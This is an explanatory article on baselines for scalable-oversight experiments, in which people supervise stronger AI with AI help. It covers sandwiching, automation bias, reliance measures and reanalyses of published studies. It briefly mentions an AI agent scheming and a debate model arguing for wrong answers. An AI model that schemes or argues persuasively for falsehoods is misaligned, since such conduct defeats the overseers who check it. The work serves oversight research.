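# Designing baselines for experiments where humans supervise stronger AI with AI help

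## What a supervision experiment compares

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on the task. Supervisors label a model's answers right or wrong, rate them or write criticisms, and developers use these judgments as part of training to push the model toward answers that earn approval. If supervisors cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible bad one, training will reward the bad one too. Most researchers in the field are working on giving supervisors AI help, such as an assistant they can question or two models that argue opposite sides. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who call the field "amplified oversight", argue that people and AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses, so the two together should in principle judge better than either alone.

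Whether they do is a matter for experiment, and the answer depends heavily on what the researchers compare the assisted people with.

### Sandwiching

To score people who supervise a superior AI, an experimenter needs someone who knows the right answers. But if someone knows them, people can still check the AI, and the experiment doesn't reproduce the worrying case, in which nobody can. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, added the practical problem that no AI at the time broadly exceeded human abilities, so oversight methods meant for such systems were often unnecessary and cumbersome on existing ones.

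The usual solution is sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and that Bowman and colleagues first put into practice. It places the model between two groups of people. The participants are non-experts who understand the task and try in good faith, but lack some knowledge or skill they need to do the task reliably or check the model's work. The model has most of the ability the task needs but does not reliably apply it. The expert evaluators have all the skill the task needs, and their judgement represents the best supervision anyone could give.

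Medical advice is the standard example. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. Can a group of people with no medical training get only sound advice from it, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature?

Participants may not use any expert help, including anything experts have already written. The experts evaluate the model's performance only after the participants are convinced that it performs well. An earlier hint from an expert would ruin the test, because the participants' success might come from the hint rather than the oversight method. It would also break the analogy with supervising an AI that outperforms every expert, where nobody could tell the supervisors that they had gone wrong. Bowman and colleagues therefore want methods that work on the first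 attempt, without such feedback. The experts' final evaluation lets the researchers measure how often a method fails while the failures are still harmless.

Few experiments follow the design exactly. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of existing multiple-choice tests, which is cheaper but doesn't show how well an expert could have made the model perform. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts could steer a model to a professional specification for a website. In their main comparison, a second language model simulated the non-expert and a third did the grading. They checked both models against real people, but the main scores still come from simulated users, who may not tire, skim or give in the way people do.

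### The arms and the reference standard

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. Three matter for oversight.

In the human-alone arm, people do the task without the AI under study, but they usually still have other tools. Their score means little unless the reader knows which tools and how much time they had. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had the same medical students prescribe medicines with and without automatic error alerts, and the students could consult a standard drug reference even without the alerts. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and that limit created much of the gap that the model then filled.

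In the AI-alone arm, researchers score the AI's own answers, without a human participant. The prompt affects the AI's score much as time and tools affect people's scores, so a carelessly prompted model is easy to beat. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it a few good examples, makes it perform well, even if it does badly when given only the question.

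In the assisted arm, people decide with access to the AI's answer, its arguments or some other help from it.

All three need the same reference standard, which is the source of the answers counted as correct. It can be an answer key, a panel of experts or an event that later happened. The standard is least reliable on the questions where oversight matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points to research questions on which experts themselves disagree, such as how strongly one experiment suggests that an AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers would reject). On such questions, a low score may show that the participants erred, or only that they agreed with a different expert.

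### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose people working alone answer 55% of a set of questions correctly, the AI alone answers 75%, and people with the AI's help answer 70%. The help is a success compared with the human-alone arm, because it raised people's scores by 15 points, but a failure compared with the AI-alone arm, because they would have scored another 5 points by accepting every AI answer.

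Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name each comparison in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. Augmentation means that the assisted arm beats the human-alone arm. Synergy means that it beats the better of the human-alone and AI-alone arms. The invented scores show augmentation without synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe a real experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews that had almost the same result. The same experimenters also had people classify photographs of birds, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy, and in that task people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

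| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Assisted | Gain over human alone | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 55% | 75% | 70% | +15 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI, while people who do barely better than chance do not. Two tasks are too few to establish this, but if it is right, it is a problem for oversight, where people are assumed to be weaker than the AI.

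Many experiments cannot show whether there was synergy because nobody scored the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI. All of them compared assisted people with people alone, but only 171 (about 9%) also included a score for the AI alone.

Synergy seems a fair standard for oversight experiments, even though Vaccaro and colleagues grant that augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. Oversight seems to be such a case, because we can't rely on an untrusted model to check its own answers. But a supervisor who approves every answer without reading it gets the same score as the AI alone, and one who scores lower has changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In *Confirmation bias*,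 Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore ask researchers to test whether an oversight method outperforms simple deference to the model.

Comparing average scores isn't enough, because an average hides which answers the supervisors changed. Suppose an AI answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One group of supervisors overrules 15 of its right answers and corrects 10 of its 25 errors. Another overrules 5 right answers and corrects no errors. Both groups score 70. If the AI's errors are the dangerous part, most people would prefer the first group, but the overall scores don't distinguish it from the second.

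### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. In the example, the supervisors who corrected 10 errors over-relied on 15 of the 25 questions the AI got wrong and under-relied on 15 of the 75 it got right. The group that corrected nothing over-relied on all 25. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that a questionnaire about trust does not show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. How often people agree with the AI is no better a guide, since someone who accepts every answer from an accurate system will seem to be relying on it well.

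Measured rates of over-reliance depend on how it is defined. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counted over-reliance only when a team switched from a right answer to a wrong one. By this definition, the AI misled teams 1.7% of the time, while teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice. The definition excludes teams that were wrong both before and after seeing the advice. It also requires the experimenter to record each team's answer before showing the AI's, a step that a simple assisted arm does not include.

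Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that this bias produces. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

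In one of Skitka's experiments, eighty students did a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended actions. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, on average, those with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

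Yet the monitor helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, and students without it to 83.68. Skitka did not include an AI-alone arm, but its score can be inferred. The monitor was right on 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The assisted students could also see perfectly accurate gauges, but they scored less than one event higher than that.

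Counting omission errors properly requires a human-alone arm, because people also miss things when they work without a machine. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students using software that failed to flag a dangerous prescription overlooked the danger in 77.8% of scenarios. The same students overlooked the danger in 49.1% of scenarios when they worked without alerts, so only the difference of about 29 percentage points is evidence of automation bias.

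### Deference and deferral

Deference means that a person adopts the AI's answer without checking it independently. It is different from deferral, which is a rule for dividing up cases. Under such a rule, the AI or a router (software that assigns cases) hands a case to the human, or the human hands it to the AI. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral systems that either answer a query automatically or pass it to a human expert, and it counts the experts' limited time as one of the costs.

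In a clinic that screens X-rays, deferral means that the software clears the easy images itself and sends the rest to a radiologist, so everyone knows who decided each case. Deference occurs when the radiologist is supposed to read every image but signs whatever the software suggests. The records then show a human decision that the radiologist didn't really make. An experimenter can identify a deferral rule from the experiment's design, but detecting deference requires cases in which the AI is wrong.

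Deferring to the AI is sometimes reasonable. A person who scores 55% alongside an AI that scores 75% will usually do best by accepting its answers, though that person then adds nothing as a supervisor. But people may defer just as readily when the AI is less reliable. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people received AI advice that was usually wrong. They became more confident, less accurate and less willing to withhold an answer, and paying them for accuracy did not significantly weaken this last effect. The drop in accuracy is partly a result of giving people such bad advice. The drop in willingness to say "I don't know" is more informative, because people typically move only about a third of the way toward advice from others.

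### How far the medical comparison holds

Much of the evidence on assisted judgement comes from medicine, where doctors have worked with computer aids for decades and researchers can often establish who was right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists medicine among the fields where researchers can check over-reliance against verifiable outcomes, which is much harder for life choices or ethical judgements. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10% of cases. Where no outcome exists, researchers can build a reference standard in advance. Lyell and colleagues, for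 example, had doctors and pharmacists help write scenarios that each contained a single unmistakable prescribing error.

A doctor, though, is usually a trained expert who may recognise bad advice on sight, while sandwiching deliberately picks participants who lack the relevant knowledge. Even so, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that experts as well as novices monitored automated systems laxly, and that simple practice did not fix this. Medicine's failures therefore probably carry over to oversight better than its successes do. If trained people miss what the software misses, untrained people likely will too, but a doctor who catches the software's mistake may be relying on knowledge that a non-expert supervisor would not have.

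The older software was also not built to persuade. A prescribing alert is a fixed warning with a few details attached, whereas a language model writes fluent, confident prose and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, tends to agree with what its user already believes. Some oversight methods deliberately add to this pressure. In a debate, for example, one model has an incentive to make the best possible case for a wrong answer. But a supervisor can also cross-examine a language model and look for contradictions, which is impossible with a prescribing alert. Error rates from the older medical studies could therefore be lower or higher than those in oversight, and finding out which requires experiments with language models.

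## How a supervisor's score follows from the AI's accuracy

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the chance that an assisted person's final answer is right when the AI is right, and *w* the chance that it is right when the AI is wrong. The AI is right on a share *a* of the questions, and the person gets a fraction *r* of those. It is wrong on the remaining 1 − *a*, and the person gets a fraction *w* of those. The person's accuracy, *T*, is the sum:

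T = a·r + (1 − a)·w

Both groups of supervisors scored 70 with an AI that was 75% accurate. The group that corrected 10 errors has r = 60/75 = 0.8 and w = 10/25 = 0.4. The group that corrected none has r = 70/75, or about 0.93, and w = 0.

To score higher than *a*, a supervisor must correct more wrong answers, (1 − a)·w, than they spoil right ones, a·(1 − r). Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

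w / (1 − r) > a / (1 − a)

The left side is how many times more likely the supervisor is to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. The right side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one, which is 3 when the AI is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a supervisor who spoils one right answer in 20 has to fix 95% of the wrong ones to match the AI's accuracy.

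People can fall well short of the easier target. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants using one version of the interface followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, and they needed to be 3 times as likely to match the AI. If every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they scored about 62%, which is 13 points below the AI.

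With another version of the interface, participants followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%), which raises the score to about 67%. Most of the gain comes from agreeing with the AI more often rather than from better judgement. Someone who accepted the same share of the AI's answers as participants did in each version, but at random, would have gone from about 57% to 62%. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) makes the general point that following an AI more often, even blindly, raises expected accuracy without making people any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

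### Why a better AI can turn a gain into a loss

If the AI's accuracy *a* rises while *r* and *w* stay the same, the supervisor has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. The supervisor's gain over the AI falls to zero when *a* reaches w / (w + 1 − r).

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes counts that allow this calculation for real clinicians. In one of its seven case studies, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips, first alone and then with advice from a working AI tool. The AI was right 73% of the time and the endoscopists alone 77%. With advice they scored 80%, so there was synergy. Their *r* was 0.945 and their *w* about 0.42, which puts the break-even point at an AI accuracy of 88%. With a 95% accurate AI and the same *r* and *w*, they would score 92%. That is 12 points higher than with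 the original tool but 3 points below the AI, even though they would still catch about 42% of its errors.

In practice *r* and *w* would probably change. People who notice that the AI has improved may overrule it less, which raises *r*. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people may stop looking for them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, which would tend to lower *w*. The calculation assumes that the supervisor's skill and habits don't change, so it isn't a forecast.

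### Beating both parties without checking anything

Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, knows which ones those are, and accepts the AI's answer to all the others. This is the know-or-defer rule. If the AI is as accurate on the other questions as it is overall, the team's score is:

T = k + (1 − k)·a

If k = 0.3 on four-choice questions, a person working alone answers 30% from knowledge and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those guesses right, for a score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5%. With an AI that is right 57% of the time, the team scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 69.9%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it scores 96.5%.

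With either AI, the team scores higher than the person or the AI alone, even though the person never examined an AI answer. In the earlier formula, r = 1 and w = k. The person never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so the break-even condition holds for any AI that is less than perfect. The team's gain over the AI is k·(1 − a), which is 12.9 points for the weaker AI and 1.5 points for the stronger one.

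Synergy alone therefore doesn't show that supervision took place. An oversight method that involves real checking should also beat the know-or-defer rule, and researchers can test this on data from experiments where people question an AI assistant. They can estimate *k* by correcting the human-alone score for lucky guesses: (0.475 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.3. This assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. If people can rule out two of the four options, they will guess better than chance, and the estimate of *k* will be too high.

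People are also sometimes certain but wrong. If a person insists on wrong answers to a further share *f* of the questions, the team's score drops to k + (1 − k − f)·a. The team then beats the AI only if the accuracy of the answers the person insists on, k / (k + f), is higher than *a*. With k = 0.3 and f = 0.03, that accuracy is 91%, so the person raises the score from 57% to 68% when working with the 57% AI, but lowers it from 95% to about 94% when working with the 95% AI.

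### Shared errors and the ceiling

The know-or-defer formula also assumes independence, meaning the AI is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. This is often false, because a question that is easy for a person may be easy for the AI too. Either way, the gain over the AI is the share of all questions that the person knows and the AI gets wrong. If the 57% AI is right on 90% of the questions the person knows, the gain shrinks from 12.9 points to 3 points (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), and if it is right on all of them, the gain is zero.

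The endoscopists tended to make errors on the same readings as the AI. Before they saw any advice, they were right on 86% of the readings that the AI got right, but on only 52% of those it got wrong.

Overlap between the person's errors and the AI's also limits how accurate any method of combining their answers can be. If the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's, the team's accuracy cannot exceed one minus the chance that both are wrong. The endoscopists' first answers were wrong 23% of the time and the AI's 27%. If these errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6% of readings, and the team's maximum accuracy would have been 94%. In fact, both were wrong on 13%, so the maximum was 87%.

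Real people can exceed this ceiling because they can reject an answer on which they and the AI agree. The endoscopists ended up right on 245 of the 1,371 readings that they and the AI had both got wrong. But they also ended up wrong on 173 readings that both had got right, so some of the 245 corrections may have been luck.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. People with the same agreement fraction can have very different scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. They score 100% if they override only its wrong answers, and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

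Agreement is also an ambiguous sign of reliance, because the person might have given the same answer without the AI. The switch fraction, one of the measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), therefore covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and is the share of those cases in which they changed it to match. For numerical answers, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves their answer towards the advice.

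None of these measures separates good switches from bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

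The endoscopists scored 77% for relative AI reliance and 64% for relative self-reliance. Labels for reliance vary across this literature, though. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

Synergy depends on both percentages and on the number of cases behind each. Campagner and colleagues proved that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer they share with the AI, the team beats both exactly when the person overrules the AI rightly more often than wrongly. This is the same break-even condition, expressed in counts of disagreements.

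Synergy occurred in three of Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the counts indicate that clinicians did worse than the AI mainly because they relied on it too little. Those whose first answer was wrong kept it against right advice 59% to 84% of the time, and those whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. This differs from the paper's own account, which describes a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. All seven studies asked clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may have made them more inclined to defend that diagnosis.

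Researchers do not agree on when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria for over-reliance, one of which is that people accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. By that standard, anyone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time over-relies on it, even if they could not score higher any other way.

### The best score the information allows

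Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose a person and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 45, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 15. Always following the AI scores 75, and always following the person scores 55. Guo and colleagues call the higher score, 75, the rational baseline.

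Suppose that 12 of the 40 disputed questions concern something the person has seen first-hand, and the person is right on nine of those 12 but on only one of the other 28. An ideal decision-maker would follow the person on the 12 and the AI on the 28, and would score 45 + 9 + 27 = 81. This score, the rational benchmark, is lower than the ceiling of 85 because reaching 85 would take information that nobody has.

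A supervisor who follows the AI on all 40 disputed questions scores 75, six points below the benchmark. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall reliance loss because it comes from following the AI too often. A supervisor who follows it on 28 disputed questions picked at random scores 69 on average. They follow the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does but don't pick the right questions, so all 12 missing points are discrimination loss. Telling them to trust the AI more or less would not help them recognize which questions to follow it on.

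The distinction led Guo and colleagues to reinterpret some earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues had given people multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams scored higher than either the people or the AI alone, and the experimenters suspected that over-reliance had kept explanations from helping further. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their score very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the score of the AI alone, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. This made the experiment a poor test for synergy.

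The method requires the experimenter to know what each person would have answered without the AI. It also treats the final decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it gives no credit for a third answer the two might reach together. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a rule fitted to a set of cases will score too well on those same cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound from the raw data and a lower bound after grouping similar cases.

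### What confidence cannot settle

Settling disagreements in favor of whoever is more confident can give less accurate answers than the less accurate party would give alone, even when both parties are calibrated. Calibrated means that when a party gives a 90% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" in 90% of those cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' stated probabilities into an answer. A rule that never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the situation, must follow the same party every time, except when the other party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities doesn't meet this condition, so it can also do worse than the less accurate party.

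Confidence that is accurate overall may be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees. A doctor might be 90% confident in each of 100 diagnoses and right in 90 of them. If the AI disagrees on 12, and those include all ten of the doctor's errors, the doctor is right on only two of the 12.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of success based on calibration alone, but it doesn't imply that collaboration usually fails. Peng and colleagues suggest that independent errors, or data on how often each party is right when they disagree, can make success possible. The exception for certainty also explains why the know-or-defer rule works, since under that rule the person overrides the AI only on questions they truly know.

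*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who overlook the evidence they share with an AI. For example, a doctor counts a test result twice if they read it and then treat an AI's opinion based on the same test as independent confirmation. In the model, a person estimates a number by combining their own evidence with the AI's as if the two had nothing in common. The overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Any AI improves the person's estimate if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes it less accurate than it would be without help if the overlap is above one half.

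If the person keeps combining the evidence in the same way, a sufficiently good AI does better alone than the assisted person. The following figures assume that the person's evidence is as precise as their prior expectations, where precision is the inverse of the error variance. With an overlap of 67%, the assisted person beats both the AI alone and the unassisted person only while the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10 times the person's own. With an overlap of 45%, the upper limit is 1.55 times, and there is no lower limit. Above 75%, there is no such range. None of this would apply to a person who allowed for the overlap correctly, because seeing the advice could never make them less accurate.

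### When nobody sees the right answer

Calculating *r* and *w* requires knowing the right answer to every question, but outside the laboratory the decision itself may prevent anyone from finding it out. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns whether the arrested person would have returned to court without it. Similarly, if a supervisor blocks an action that an AI proposed, nobody learns what the action would have done.

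*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that an experiment can still compare assisted people with people alone if it randomises which cases come with an AI recommendation. Suppose that when judges see recommendations, they release three fewer people per 100 who then cause no trouble. Randomisation gives the cases with and without recommendations about the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released, so the judges must have demanded unnecessary bail from three more people per 100 when they saw recommendations. Researchers can therefore work out the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate.

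The method requires that the recommendation affect the outcome only through the judge's decision, and that one case not influence the next. It defines a correct decision by what the person would have done if released without bail, and ignores whether bail would have changed their behaviour. The AI decided no cases alone in the experiment, so the method gives only a range of possible differences between its decisions and the human ones.

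Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a simple scoring formula supplied the recommendations. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judges did not see it and 75% when they did, but seeing it did not significantly reduce their errors. Even the range for the formula alone was narrow enough to show that the formula would have made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it.

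## Experiments in which people question an AI assistant

The simplest kind of AI help is a chat assistant that people can question before they answer. Bowman and colleagues used one in the first sandwiching experiment, in 2022, and found clear synergy. People with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best, and 18 to 28 points higher than people alone. Several later experiments did not find synergy. They measured the AI's own accuracy differently, or used questions to which people had little knowledge to add, so the 2022 result depends a good deal on its baselines.

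### The first sandwiching experiment

Participants answered four-choice questions from two existing tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had too little time to read in full. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones.

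The experiment had five conditions. In one, people answered without the model, web search or any other outside help. In another, they could question the model however they liked before answering. The other three tested the model alone, each with a different prompt. The first prompt gave the question, and the researchers took the model's most probable answer letter. The second, used only for MMLU, gave five solved examples before the question. With the third, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained to predict human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model used it to answer.

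| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9% | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On both tests, assisted people beat the model's best score by about 10 points but scored well below experts, whose scores other researchers had put at about 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

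These figures are averages for individuals. Bowman and colleagues also combined the participants' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. With the model, the vote scored 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY. Without it, the vote scored 66% on MMLU, the same as the model's best score. So on MMLU, the model was clearly better than one unassisted person but no better than four voting together.

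People also became more confident when they had the model. Their average stated confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. If a supervisor had approved only those answers, about one in five of the approved answers on MMLU and one in eight on QuALITY would still have been wrong.

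### Choices that shaped the baselines

Five people worked on each test, but the results cover only four. Working without the model, one person in each group scored far higher than the others, reaching 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues left these two out because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. Including them would have raised the unassisted average to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The researchers acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to notice when the model's help achieves nothing.

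They also identified the high scorers using the same unassisted scores that served as the baseline. This probably did little harm here, because luck can't explain leads of 27 and 40 points. But dropping people with smaller leads would remove lucky scores from the unassisted arm only, which would make the AI's help look better than it was. Using a separate test to screen people avoids this problem.

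Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues note that anything people learned along the way would have helped them in the unassisted condition, making the model's benefit look smaller. Boredom would have made the benefit look larger. Participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for accuracy, and some may have tried less hard once the assistant was gone, although the researchers thought everyone made a serious effort.

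The unassisted questions were also a different random sample from the assisted ones, and the model's scores come from the full validation sets of both tests. With 100 questions, random sampling can easily shift an average by two to four points, which is probably too little to explain a 10-point lead but enough to make finer comparisons unreliable. Since nobody answered the same question with and without help, the design can't show which answers the model improved and which it made worse.

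Participants saw the right answer after each question, which sandwiching normally rules out. This feedback could have taught them which tactics worked and how far to trust the model. Their accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions, so they probably learned little from it, but this comparison would miss anything they learned in the first dozen questions.

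### Applying the know-or-defer rule

Bowman and colleagues didn't check whether the assisted participants could have done as well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Their published scores are enough to calculate this with the know-or-defer formula.

On MMLU, people alone scored 57.2%. Correcting for lucky guesses among four options gives k = (0.572 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.43 as the share of answers they knew. With the model's plain-prompt accuracy of 57.2%, the rule would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%. Participants using the assistant scored 75.4%.

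On QuALITY, the same calculation gives k = 0.315 and a predicted score of about 72%, which is almost 5 points below the 76.8% that participants achieved.

The close match on MMLU means the average score there is no evidence that people examined the model's answers, because a group that never did so could have scored the same. The match also doesn't prove that they followed the rule, because they might have caught some of the model's errors by questioning it and accepted an equal number of wrong answers that they would have avoided alone.

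The match also depends on which of the model's scores goes into the formula:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Know-or-defer with the plain-prompt score | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Know-or-defer with the best-of-20 score | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| What participants scored | 75.4% | 76.8% |

With the best-of-20 score, the rule predicts the QuALITY result almost exactly, and the MMLU participants score 5 points below its prediction. Participants could ask the model to reason step by step, and many did, so the plain-prompt score understates the help they had. But they didn't have a second model choosing among 20 attempts, so the fairest figure is probably between the two scores. Differences of 5 points are also not much larger than chance variation.

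If the QuALITY participants really did beat the rule, a good explanation is that they could check what the model said against the story. The story was on the screen, so they could ask the model for a quotation and search the text for it. This worked even for people who hadn't read the story. MMLU participants had no text to check against. The best they could do was look for contradictions, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately.

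### Longer conversations, lower accuracy

Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts of these conversations for signs of what people had done. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. When Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model, the difference was larger, with 3.6 messages before a right answer and 5.8 before a wrong one. On QuALITY, accuracy did not vary with the length of the conversation.

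Recchia and colleagues concluded that the know-or-defer rule probably contributed to the good results on MMLU. The transcripts fit this explanation, since someone who knows the answer has no reason to ask. But they would look much the same if people talked for longer about hard questions and got more of them wrong, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did any harm. The statistical tests also treated 399 answers as independent, although they came from only four people. The pattern did appear again in the second experiment, which makes a fluke less likely.

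Recchia and colleagues argue that the rule would not have helped on QuALITY because nobody had time to read the story, but this seems too strong. People without the model scored 49%, when blind guessing would have scored 25%, so they could evidently find some answers by skimming, or at least rule out some options.

### How the AI's own score decides the result

In a later and much larger chat experiment, whether assisted people beat the AI depended largely on how the researchers scored it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. About 650 people answered some of them alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The researchers also scored each model on its own in two ways: a letter-only version, in which it had to reply with only a letter, and a free-text version, in which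 it could write freely before answering, as it would in a chat.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o, letter only | GPT-4o, free text | People with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |

In all three maths subjects, assisted people scored higher than both people alone and the letter-only model, but 7 to 21 points lower than the free-text model. An experimenter with only the first two baselines would have reported synergy. Assisted people also scored well below the free-text model in physics, and their 7-point lead over it on moral scenarios was not statistically significant. The plain prompt in the 2022 experiment was also letter-only, which is a reason to give more weight to the best-of-20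 scores there.

The assisted participants also did much worse than the know-or-defer rule would have. In high-school maths, they scored 70%, whereas the formula gives 88% using the free-text score.

Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of them, so overruling right answers was not the main cause of the errors. It had given a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. The participants couldn't paste the question into the chat, and in most of these conversations they began by asking something different from the original question, often leaving out a detail that the model needed.

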